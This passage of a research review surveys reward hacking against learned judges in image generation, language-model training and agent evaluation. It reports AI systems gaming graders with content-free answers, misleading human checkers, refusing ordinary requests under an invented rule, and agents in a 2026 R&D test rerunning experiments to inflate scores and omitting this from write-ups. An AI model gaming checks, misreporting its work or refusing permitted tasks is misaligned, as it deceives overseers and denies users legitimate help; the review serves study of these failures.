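The version of TextNorm used in the fine-tuning experiments combined ImageReward and PickScore. When people compared how well the images matched the prompts, TextNorm got twice as many wins as the ordinary rewards. Human ratings are better evidence than agreement between related judges, but these ratings covered only the match to the prompt.

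### Scoring sets of images

Scoring each image separately encourages repetition, which a reward for a whole set of images can directly penalise. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used FID as such a reward in reinforcement learning.

The researchers score new images in groups of 50, because one score shared by 50,000 images would give almost no guidance about which ones to make more often. They keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes, and recalculate FID. A low FID gives those 50 images a high reward, and training makes images like them more likely. The current generator makes a new pool every ten steps.

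SiT-XL/2, a diffusion-type generator for ImageNet classes, was trained for 450 steps with FID as a set-level reward, and its FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. The same generator trained on ImageReward ended with an FID of 34.26, and its images had rainbow patterns and little variety. The comparison favours the set-level reward, because only the first run was trained on FID.

FID is itself a learned judge, so the improvement could also be partly an exploit. The Fréchet distance in DINOv2's feature space, which played no part in training, fell by 28%, from 230 to 165. FID fell by 30%, so the two distances improved almost equally, unlike in Yang and colleagues' run on Inception features alone. Most of the gain for SiT-XL/2 therefore looks real, perhaps because the generator started with plenty of room to improve. Recall, a measure of variety, fell by 3.5%, but coverage, a related measure, rose by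 2.9%. The study included no human ratings.

Li, Xu and colleagues also used the reward to choose how to average eight saved versions of a generator. This lowered the FID of EDM2-XS from 3.74 to 3.52 and that of the larger EDM2-S from 2.57 to 2.52. The second improvement is about as large as the random variation that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured for a face generator, so it may be due to chance.

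Other teams combine a set-level term with a score for single images. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a leave-one-out version of FID to give each image its own share of the set's score. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises the generator when its output as a whole moves away from the original distribution. It reports the same peak reward as with a KL penalty and up to 29% more diversity. A set-level term still can't penalise an error that its features don't capture, which is why AdvFD keeps training one of its judges.

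### How the methods compare

The teams used different generators and rewards, so their results don't show which method works best. Few of them looked for specific exploits after applying a countermeasure, so the entries for exploits that may remain are mostly inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Exploit it reduces | What may remain | Main cost | Did people check the images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
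| Adversarially trained judge | Noise exploits | Lettering, strong colour | Retraining, less accurate classification | No, only the judge's agreement with people |
| KL penalty on every image | Loss of variety, ignored prompts | Exploits already common in the original output | Slower gains, less exploration | No |
| KL penalty where judges disagree | Images that score highly on one judge only | Exploits that work on all the judges | Running two more judges | No |
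| Flattened judge | Scores that depend on tiny details | Lettering, strong colour | Extra gradient calculations | Yes, 17 people |
| Contrasting prompts | Style that raises the score for any prompt | Lettering that fits the prompt | Several scores per image | Yes, for match to the prompt |
| Set-level reward | Loss of variety | Errors that the features miss | Real images for reference, about 8% of computing time for FID | No |

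## The recurring exploits, tested on judges of language

Each of the five recurring exploits appeared in several kinds of image judge:

| Exploit | Image judges | What the images were like |
|---|---|---|
| Noise exploit | ImageNet classifiers, Inception Score, FID, CLIP | Static with excellent scores |
| Cue substitution | ImageNet classifiers, CLIP, LLaVA | Stitching without a baseball, written words in place of objects |
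| Style inflation | VMAF, HPS, LAION aesthetic predictor, Arena's preference model | Too much contrast or colour, a drift towards paintings or photographs |
| Loss of variety | GAN discriminators, LAION aesthetic predictor, object detectors | Similar or near-identical pictures |
| Unpenalised defect | HPS, Grounding DINO, FID | Malformed objects, artefacts that Inception's features miss |

If these exploits come from optimising against learned judges in general, judges of language should be vulnerable to them too. Developers mainly use two kinds, reward models and language-model graders. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. Like an image preference model, it learns from choices between outputs, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. Fine-tuning a language model to raise that score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback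 (RLHF). A language-model grader is an ordinary chat model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two.

The image record suggests a prediction for each exploit, and each prediction could turn out wrong:

- Noise exploit: graders will accept some answers with no content, and training will sometimes find such answers unaided. This fails if graders reject them, or if only deliberate attacks produce them.
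- Cue substitution: confident wording, citations or invented details will raise the scores of wrong answers and become more common in training. This fails if scores depend on correctness and ignore such signs.
- Style inflation: training will make answers longer and more heavily formatted, and correcting for this will change leaderboards. This fails if the rankings hardly move.
- Loss of variety: a model's answers will become more alike mainly during preference training. This fails if most of the loss happens at another stage.
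- Unpenalised defect: errors that the judge doesn't register will become more common in training. This fails if they stay at their original level.

### Gold models and the 2022 scaling laws

Testing such predictions requires quality ratings for very many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with another learned judge, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these labels and then optimised a language model against a proxy. Because the gold model had supplied all the labels, they could treat its score as the true quality and measure it as often as they liked.

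They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes its weights. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

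best-of-n: R = d( α − βd )

reinforcement learning: R = d( α − β log d )

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly exploitation lowers it. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gold score would return to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising.

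Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because selection would still raise true quality, as in the earlier example of picking the best-scoring model. For true quality to fall, the errors must be worse in the kinds of answers that optimisation favours.

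"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The paper notes that this result could depend on its training settings.

### Newer results on overoptimisation

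*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the original model is at most

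σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and even the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 40%. With a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. More data does help, but developers can't expect to collect their way out of the problem.

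Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the proxy's gain was unearned. Their measure is

1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in proxy score)

so if the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, 40% of the gain is unearned. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against small reward models from the same two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain was unearned. But the gold score levelled off where the 2022 curves would have it fall, and it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

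Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because a penalty that works like early stopping can stop a model before the decline begins. But a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. Adding one failed to prevent it in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models against graders with 1.7 to 14 billion weights that gave a score without reasoning first. By the end of training, every language model had severely exploited its grader, as measured by the larger model that had labelled the graders' training data. Exploitation took longer to appear with larger graders.

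### Answers with no content

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested graders with a "null model" that gives the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's, their best constant answer had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. Answers that contained only self-praise or a request to win scored below 1%. The successful answer caused GPT-4 to confuse the instructions in its input with the answers it was comparing.

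Such an answer has to be made deliberately, like the static that researchers optimised to get a low FID. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an unplanned case. They were training a language model with a grader that compared each response with the correct answer. The run collapsed, and the model produced only short, generic openings with no solution, which the grader kept accepting.

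They then gave ten content-free responses to a range of graders. On a benchmark of general questions, the graders accepted the following shares as correct:

| Grader | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
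| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large Qwen model did far worse than the small one, so size was no protection. For the retrained version, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge still agreed well with people on normal answers. Retraining on fooling images had worked less well for image classifiers, but those researchers searched for new exploits after retraining. Zhao and colleagues used responses chosen in advance, so their test doesn't show what exploits a language model trained against the new judge would find.

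The prediction holds for these graders. It is less clear how much this matters today, because o1 and Claude 4 already rejected nearly all the trivial responses on this benchmark, and stronger models have since replaced every general-purpose grader in the table.

### Confident wording and invented details

Several studies add a sign of quality to an answer without improving its content. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), fake references, especially quotations and books, influenced most language-model graders. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues added such signs to the worse answer in pairs that people had already compared. They counted only the pairs that a grader had judged correctly before the signs were added, so that a lack of knowledge wouldn't look like bias. The 12 biases they tested include preferences for cited authorities, confident wording and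 concrete details such as numbers. Current graders still showed substantial biases, though the pattern varied by grader.

Some cues are accidents of the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

These studies show that judges respond to cues, but the prediction is also that training will exploit this. Wang and colleagues tested the second claim by asking their models about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. The honest answer was that the model couldn't verify them. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

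| Language model | Trained against | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

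The Qwen reward model scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, and the language models trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama reward model did not give higher scores for the invented details in Qwen's answers. Models trained against the Llama reward model learned to explain how to look up the answer, even when they could have given it. This looks diligent and reduced invention, but it made the models nearly useless for factual questions. Neither reward model scored correct answers higher than wrong ones.

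This is good evidence for cue substitution, though the cue depends on the judge. The same was true in image training, where one judge pushed pictures towards paintings and another towards photographs. The language models and reward models in this experiment had fewer than 2 billion weights each, so the rates may be quite different for large models.

### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues also compared public versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from before and after preference training. The share of answers with structured formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively. In their own training runs, answers also became longer, in one case going from 218 to 847 tokens (words or parts of words). They estimate that length accounted for 14% to 30% of the unearned reward. Formatting accounted for 35% when both models came from the Qwen family, but at most 4% under the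 Llama reward model.

Leaderboards now try to remove such effects. *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of conversations with models that can process images, extends the Bradley–Terry formula with style features:

P( people prefer A to B ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−( s_A − s_B + γ · (z_A − z_B) ) )

Here s is a model's strength, z lists features of its answer, such as length and the number of headings, and γ measures how much each feature influences voters. Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's answers are one unit longer and γ for length is 0.4. A then wins 60% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would rate A as stronger, but the extended formula attributes its extra wins to length. Some models, such as InternVL, dropped sharply in the ranking once *VisionArena* controlled for style.

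*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its rank correlation with votes on Chatbot Arena (the text version of Arena) from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up, possibly because developers of open models had been optimising for the benchmark and had exploited its preference for long answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied a similar correction to another automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, and to human votes, and the two corrected rankings agreed 98.6% of the time.

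The corrections noticeably change individual rankings, as predicted, but the correlation was already 0.94 before any correction, so the overall order was mostly right. A correction can also create a new exploit. The constant answer that fooled GPT-4 was short, so controlling for length raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Not every judge favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better when the correct answer was concise, including one from AllenAI that scored 81.2% on concise answers and 56.2% on wordy ones. People don't always prefer length either. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators who had to justify each choice between short role-playing texts picked the longer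 one only 51.05% of the time. Style inflation therefore seems common but avoidable, at least for length.

Penalising length directly can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on a reward that subtracted points for every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a penalty on length probably discourages it. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

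### When answers lose their variety

The earlier formula for a KL penalty of strength β gives a clear reason to expect a loss of variety, because it multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward r by e^(r/β). Suppose the original model uses two synonyms equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the model uses the first word 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this exaggeration of majority preferences and gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. At 0.01, the second word would almost never appear.

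In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at every stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 answers per prompt and used another network to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
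|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and uses no judge, caused most of the loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. The prediction that variety falls mainly in preference training therefore fails here, although Instruct lost a substantial amount at that stage. Think's examples were worked solutions from only two other models, while Instruct's came from more sources. The models that wrote the examples may have lost variety in their own training, so an earlier judge could still be partly responsible.

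Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a language model can be more varied than the text it should imitate, and that further supervised fine-tuning can correct either too little variety or too much.

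### Errors that the judge doesn't register

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong, is a good test of this prediction. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion got about the same proxy scores as answers that didn't, but their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Sycophancy hardly changed during training because the proxies neither penalised nor rewarded it.

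This contradicts the prediction as stated. A defect that the judge ignores persists, but it becomes more common only if a change that the judge rewards also produces it. Malformed objects in images fit this revised prediction too, since a generator may distort a picture while making colours stronger or objects easier to detect.

Training against a language-model grader can also encourage factual errors in long answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They compared its decisions with those of three stronger graders. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader on medical questions, the share of newly awarded criteria that all three stronger graders rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training grader, GPT-OSS-120B,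 it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even the better grader didn't solve the problem, because the checklist was incomplete. The three held-out graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the checklists rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers satisfied more criteria but also contained more false claims. The checklists for image generators similarly encouraged unrequested objects.

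People miss errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to check a model's answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading test and 18.3% on programming problems. Human checks are probably weaker evidence for difficult text than for pictures, because viewers can usually see an error such as an extra limb at a glance.

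### Discrete text, reasoning graders and checkable answers

An attack on an image can change every pixel value by an invisible amount. Text has no close equivalent, because even the smallest change replaces a whole symbol. The prediction about noise exploits is therefore weaker for text, since readers usually notice meaningless strings. Zheng and colleagues also found that an optimised string of symbols did not fool GPT-4 by itself. But random search made their handcrafted answer more effective, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that gradient-based attacks could raise the scores of invalid reasoning. This difference between images and text doesn't affect the other four predictions, which don't depend on tiny changes.

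Graders that reason before scoring are a more serious challenge to the analogy with images. Liu and colleagues trained graders to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge. Language models trained against these graders also got high scores from the gold judge, which would normally count as real improvement. But the researchers read the most successful model's answers and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and presented the refusal as correct. It also had a win rate of about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the grader.

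Reasoning therefore made the grader harder to exploit in the usual way, but training still produced an exploit, and this one fooled two held-out judges. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that asking graders to reason step by step did not reliably protect them against trivial answers. Given the low error rates of o1 and Claude 4, reasoning weakens the prediction for the simplest noise exploits, but there is little sign that it does so for the other exploits.

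A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers also doesn't show how well it will hold up in training. Two reasoning graders agreed with the gold judge almost equally well (86.0 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the second, which was smaller, had learned by imitating that judge. Models trained against the first got high scores from that grader only, while training against the second produced the exploit that also fooled the gold judge.

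Some answers can be checked without a learned judge, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. None of the five predictions applies where such a check covers everything that matters. Consistent with this, formatting in the public models stopped increasing once training switched from preferences to checkable rewards, and RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety. Programs can be checked by running tests, although models can exploit those too.

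The protection disappears when a learned judge does the checking. The graders that accepted content-free responses did so even though their input included the correct answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, models trained against judges that scored individual reasoning steps got near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated.

A fixed rule doesn't prevent exploits either if it measures the wrong thing. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written score that counted citations, legal terms and words. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because its answers grew so long that they hit the length limit before stating yes or no.

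## Judges of agent behaviour

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as a robot that opens a drawer or a program that orders groceries on a website. Developers use learned judges to decide whether an agent completed its task, both to compare agents and to train them. The judge works from a record of the run, usually video, screenshots or a log of actions, so many judges of agents are also image judges.

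### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known exploit of this kind dates from 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them a score. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the agent to maximise the reward it predicted. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

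A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

The trick works because a camera records directions but not distances. A point at a distance X to the side of the camera's axis and a distance Z in front of the camera appears in the picture at a position proportional to X/Z. A point 10 cm to the side at a distance of 1 m therefore appears in the same place as one 20 cm to the side at 2 m. A hand close to the camera can cover an object far behind it and look much as if it were grasping the object.

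This is cue substitution, like writing a number into a picture instead of drawing that many animals, except that the agent made the misleading picture by moving its hand. The trick fooled the human evaluators first. The reward model learned from their choices, so it would have rewarded the trick even if it had predicted those choices perfectly. OpenAI solved the problem without changing the evaluators, by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped them estimate depth.

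### How often judges pass failed runs

Today the judge is often a vision-language model, like those that check generated images for artefacts. For robots, it typically gets the instruction and a few video frames, and returns a verdict or an estimate of progress. For agents that use computers, it may get one or more of screenshots, the log of clicks and typing, and the agent's final answer.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two common judges of web tasks with their own, the Universal Verifier, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The last two columns show how often each judge passed a run that people had labelled a failure. The first of these covers 140 runs labelled by the researchers' colleagues, and the second covers 106 labelled by outside annotators.

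| Judge | Screenshots | Action log | Final answer | Failures passed, 140 runs | Failures passed, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | All, or the last 30 | No | Yes | 45% | 60% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Most relevant | Yes | No | 22% | 40% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Most relevant for each criterion | Yes | Yes | 1% | 8% |

Part of the difference comes from the underlying model. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge passed only 10% of the failures on the first set and 28% on the second. But it also rejected 44% of the successful runs on the first set, up from 24%, while the Universal Verifier rejected about 32% of them.

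False successes matter most when an agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent completes 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the judge passes 80% of successes and 22% of failures. The judge rewards 80 successes and 198 failures, so 71% of the rewards are undeserved. If the agent completes 800 of the 1,000 tasks, the same judge rewards 640 successes and 44 failures, so 6% of the rewards are undeserved.

Training could still work in the first case if the errors were random. With a true success rate of p, the average reward would be

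0.22 + (0.80 − 0.22) × p

which rises whenever p does. The danger is that judges make the same errors repeatedly. If a certain kind of failure nearly always passes, the agent can raise its average reward by failing in that way more often.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 expert-labelled runs by web agents. No judge's precision, the share of approved runs that had succeeded, exceeded 70%. The judges were even worse at noticing side effects, such as buying things the user hadn't asked for. When GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. Penalising an agent for every reported side effect would therefore mostly punish harmless runs, but ignoring side effects would let agents cause them without penalty.

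Inflated judgments also affect published results. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For the smaller Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. Rosset and colleagues treated the Universal Verifier, their own judge, as the reference, but it had agreed with people far better than WebVoyager's judge had.

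### Inspecting the computer

A screenshot can show an edited document without showing whether the agent saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a judge that investigates after the agent stops. The judge lists the task's requirements, then checks each one by taking new screenshots, reading files or querying databases. It doesn't accept the agent's own report of success without other evidence, and it can decline to give a verdict.

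On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, an ordinary vision-language judge passed 15.4% of failed runs, compared with 7.7% for VeriCUA. On OSWorld, which uses desktop programs, the rates were 27.9% and 13.9%. These figures count undecided runs as failures, and VeriCUA left about a fifth undecided, which accounts for some of the improvement. Looking at the computer's files isn't enough by itself. A judge that wrote one program per task to inspect the machine passed 16.9% of failed runs on AndroidWorld and 25.9% on OSWorld, about as many as the ordinary judge, which saw only pictures.

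The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own coded tests, which can also be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of such tests on a corrected version of OSWorld. Two researchers found no failed runs among those the tests had passed, but they agreed that 34 runs the tests had rejected were successful. Some of the false successes attributed to VeriCUA and its competitors may therefore have been real.

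The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) did better. Three people checked 960 runs across 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Its agreement with them was 97.0%, after adjusting for how often it accepted runs in each application, and all 480 runs it had accepted were at least partly successful. A learned judge can thus be very accurate on a given collection of runs, but HPSv2 and the LAION predictor also agreed reasonably well with people on ordinary images before generators were trained against them.

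### Robots trained against video judges

Even judges made for robotics can miss obvious failures. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull out a drawer but failed to grasp the handle. The drawer stayed closed and the gripper fell to one side, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave the run 5 out of 5.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a task called Assemble-Nut, using an unmodified vision-language model as the judge. The judge often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the part. Over five training runs, the judge's reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

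They then improved the judge's instructions before training, using a few demonstrations by experts. A second model proposed new wordings, and a program kept those that scored higher on

(share of unfinished moments correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes correctly accepted)

Because of the small weight, false successes lower the score much more than missed ones. But the weight also creates a loophole in the search for a better judge. A wording that rejects 95% of unfinished moments and accepts every success scores 0.96, while one that makes the judge always answer "no" scores 1.00. The search rarely recovered once it had found such a wording, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. The improved instructions led to better-trained robots in simulation, and a real robot also learned to put a lid on a pot.

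In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison with 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots began with random movements, and their only reward was the judge's estimate of progress. Robots succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini. On many of the others, the judge's estimates were high even though the robots almost never succeeded.

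The researchers reviewed 100 runs by hand. In 42% of the failures they attributed to GPT-5 and 38% of those they attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, the main error was seeing success that the video contradicted. The judges sometimes took a blocked view to mean that the robot had lifted an object, almost the same mistake people made in 2017.

Their own judge, SOLE-R1, describes in words what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. It learned from both successful and failed attempts, and robots trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks. Its failures mostly came from rewards that were too low or too noisy for the robot to learn from, rather than from exploitation. A version trained almost entirely on expert runs was much easier to exploit, while removing the verbal reasoning mainly made the rewards less informative. Examples of failure seem to have mattered more than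 reasoning for resisting exploitation, which fits the idea that judges are least reliable on behaviour unlike their training data.

### When success and exploitation rise together

Researchers usually check for exploitation by measuring true success separately. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticHack* that this check can miss a growing problem. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows how different rewards changed these rates, in percentage points.

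| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned video judge | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on altered video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training on Robometer made the robot succeed more often, but also open the wrong drawer more often. When Luo and colleagues transferred the policies to a real robot, it opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 8.3% before and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. The margins of error are about 3 to 5 percentage points.

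Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The earlier formula for a KL penalty explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose 17% of attempts open the correct drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve little. If the first two outcomes both score 0.4 more than the third and β is 0.4, training multiplies their odds against the third by e ≈ 2.7. The new shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common without scoring higher than opening the correct one, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it replaces.

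Luo and colleagues tested this reasoning on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube beside a decoy, with the cubes in three different arrangements. Before training, they predicted that training on Robometer would increase stacking of the wrong cube in only one arrangement. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation found after the fact, and this one suggests that developers can sometimes find an exploit by scoring an agent's existing failures.

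To make the altered video in the last row of the table, a program redrew each frame with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, because that drawer appeared unmoved in the video given to the judge. The fix needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator or another way to redraw the scene, which an ordinary camera doesn't provide.

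### Coded tests and misleading reports

A coded test is a fixed program that checks, for example, whether a file contains the right number. It isn't learned, so a hand in front of an object can't pass for a grasp. On the web tasks in AgentRewardBench, the official coded rules had a precision of 83.8%, well above every learned judge. But they passed only 55.9% of the successes, often because an agent had reached the goal in a way the rules didn't cover.

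An agent can also exploit a score that a program calculates correctly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

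Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye excluded illegitimate improvements and compared runs of equal duration. Fable's method gave no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a better-looking result by chance, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores.

If the results of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a useless method therefore appears to gain about 1.5 points when only its best run is reported. Each measurement is correct, but choosing which one to report exploits the variation between runs, as when researchers choose a generator's checkpoint by its FID.

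The agents' write-ups made the results look even better. Fable's mentioned the repeated runs only briefly and for only some measures, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the agents' methods in detail, although these methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, rebuilt part of that method and got the highest score, but didn't name the method in its write-up.

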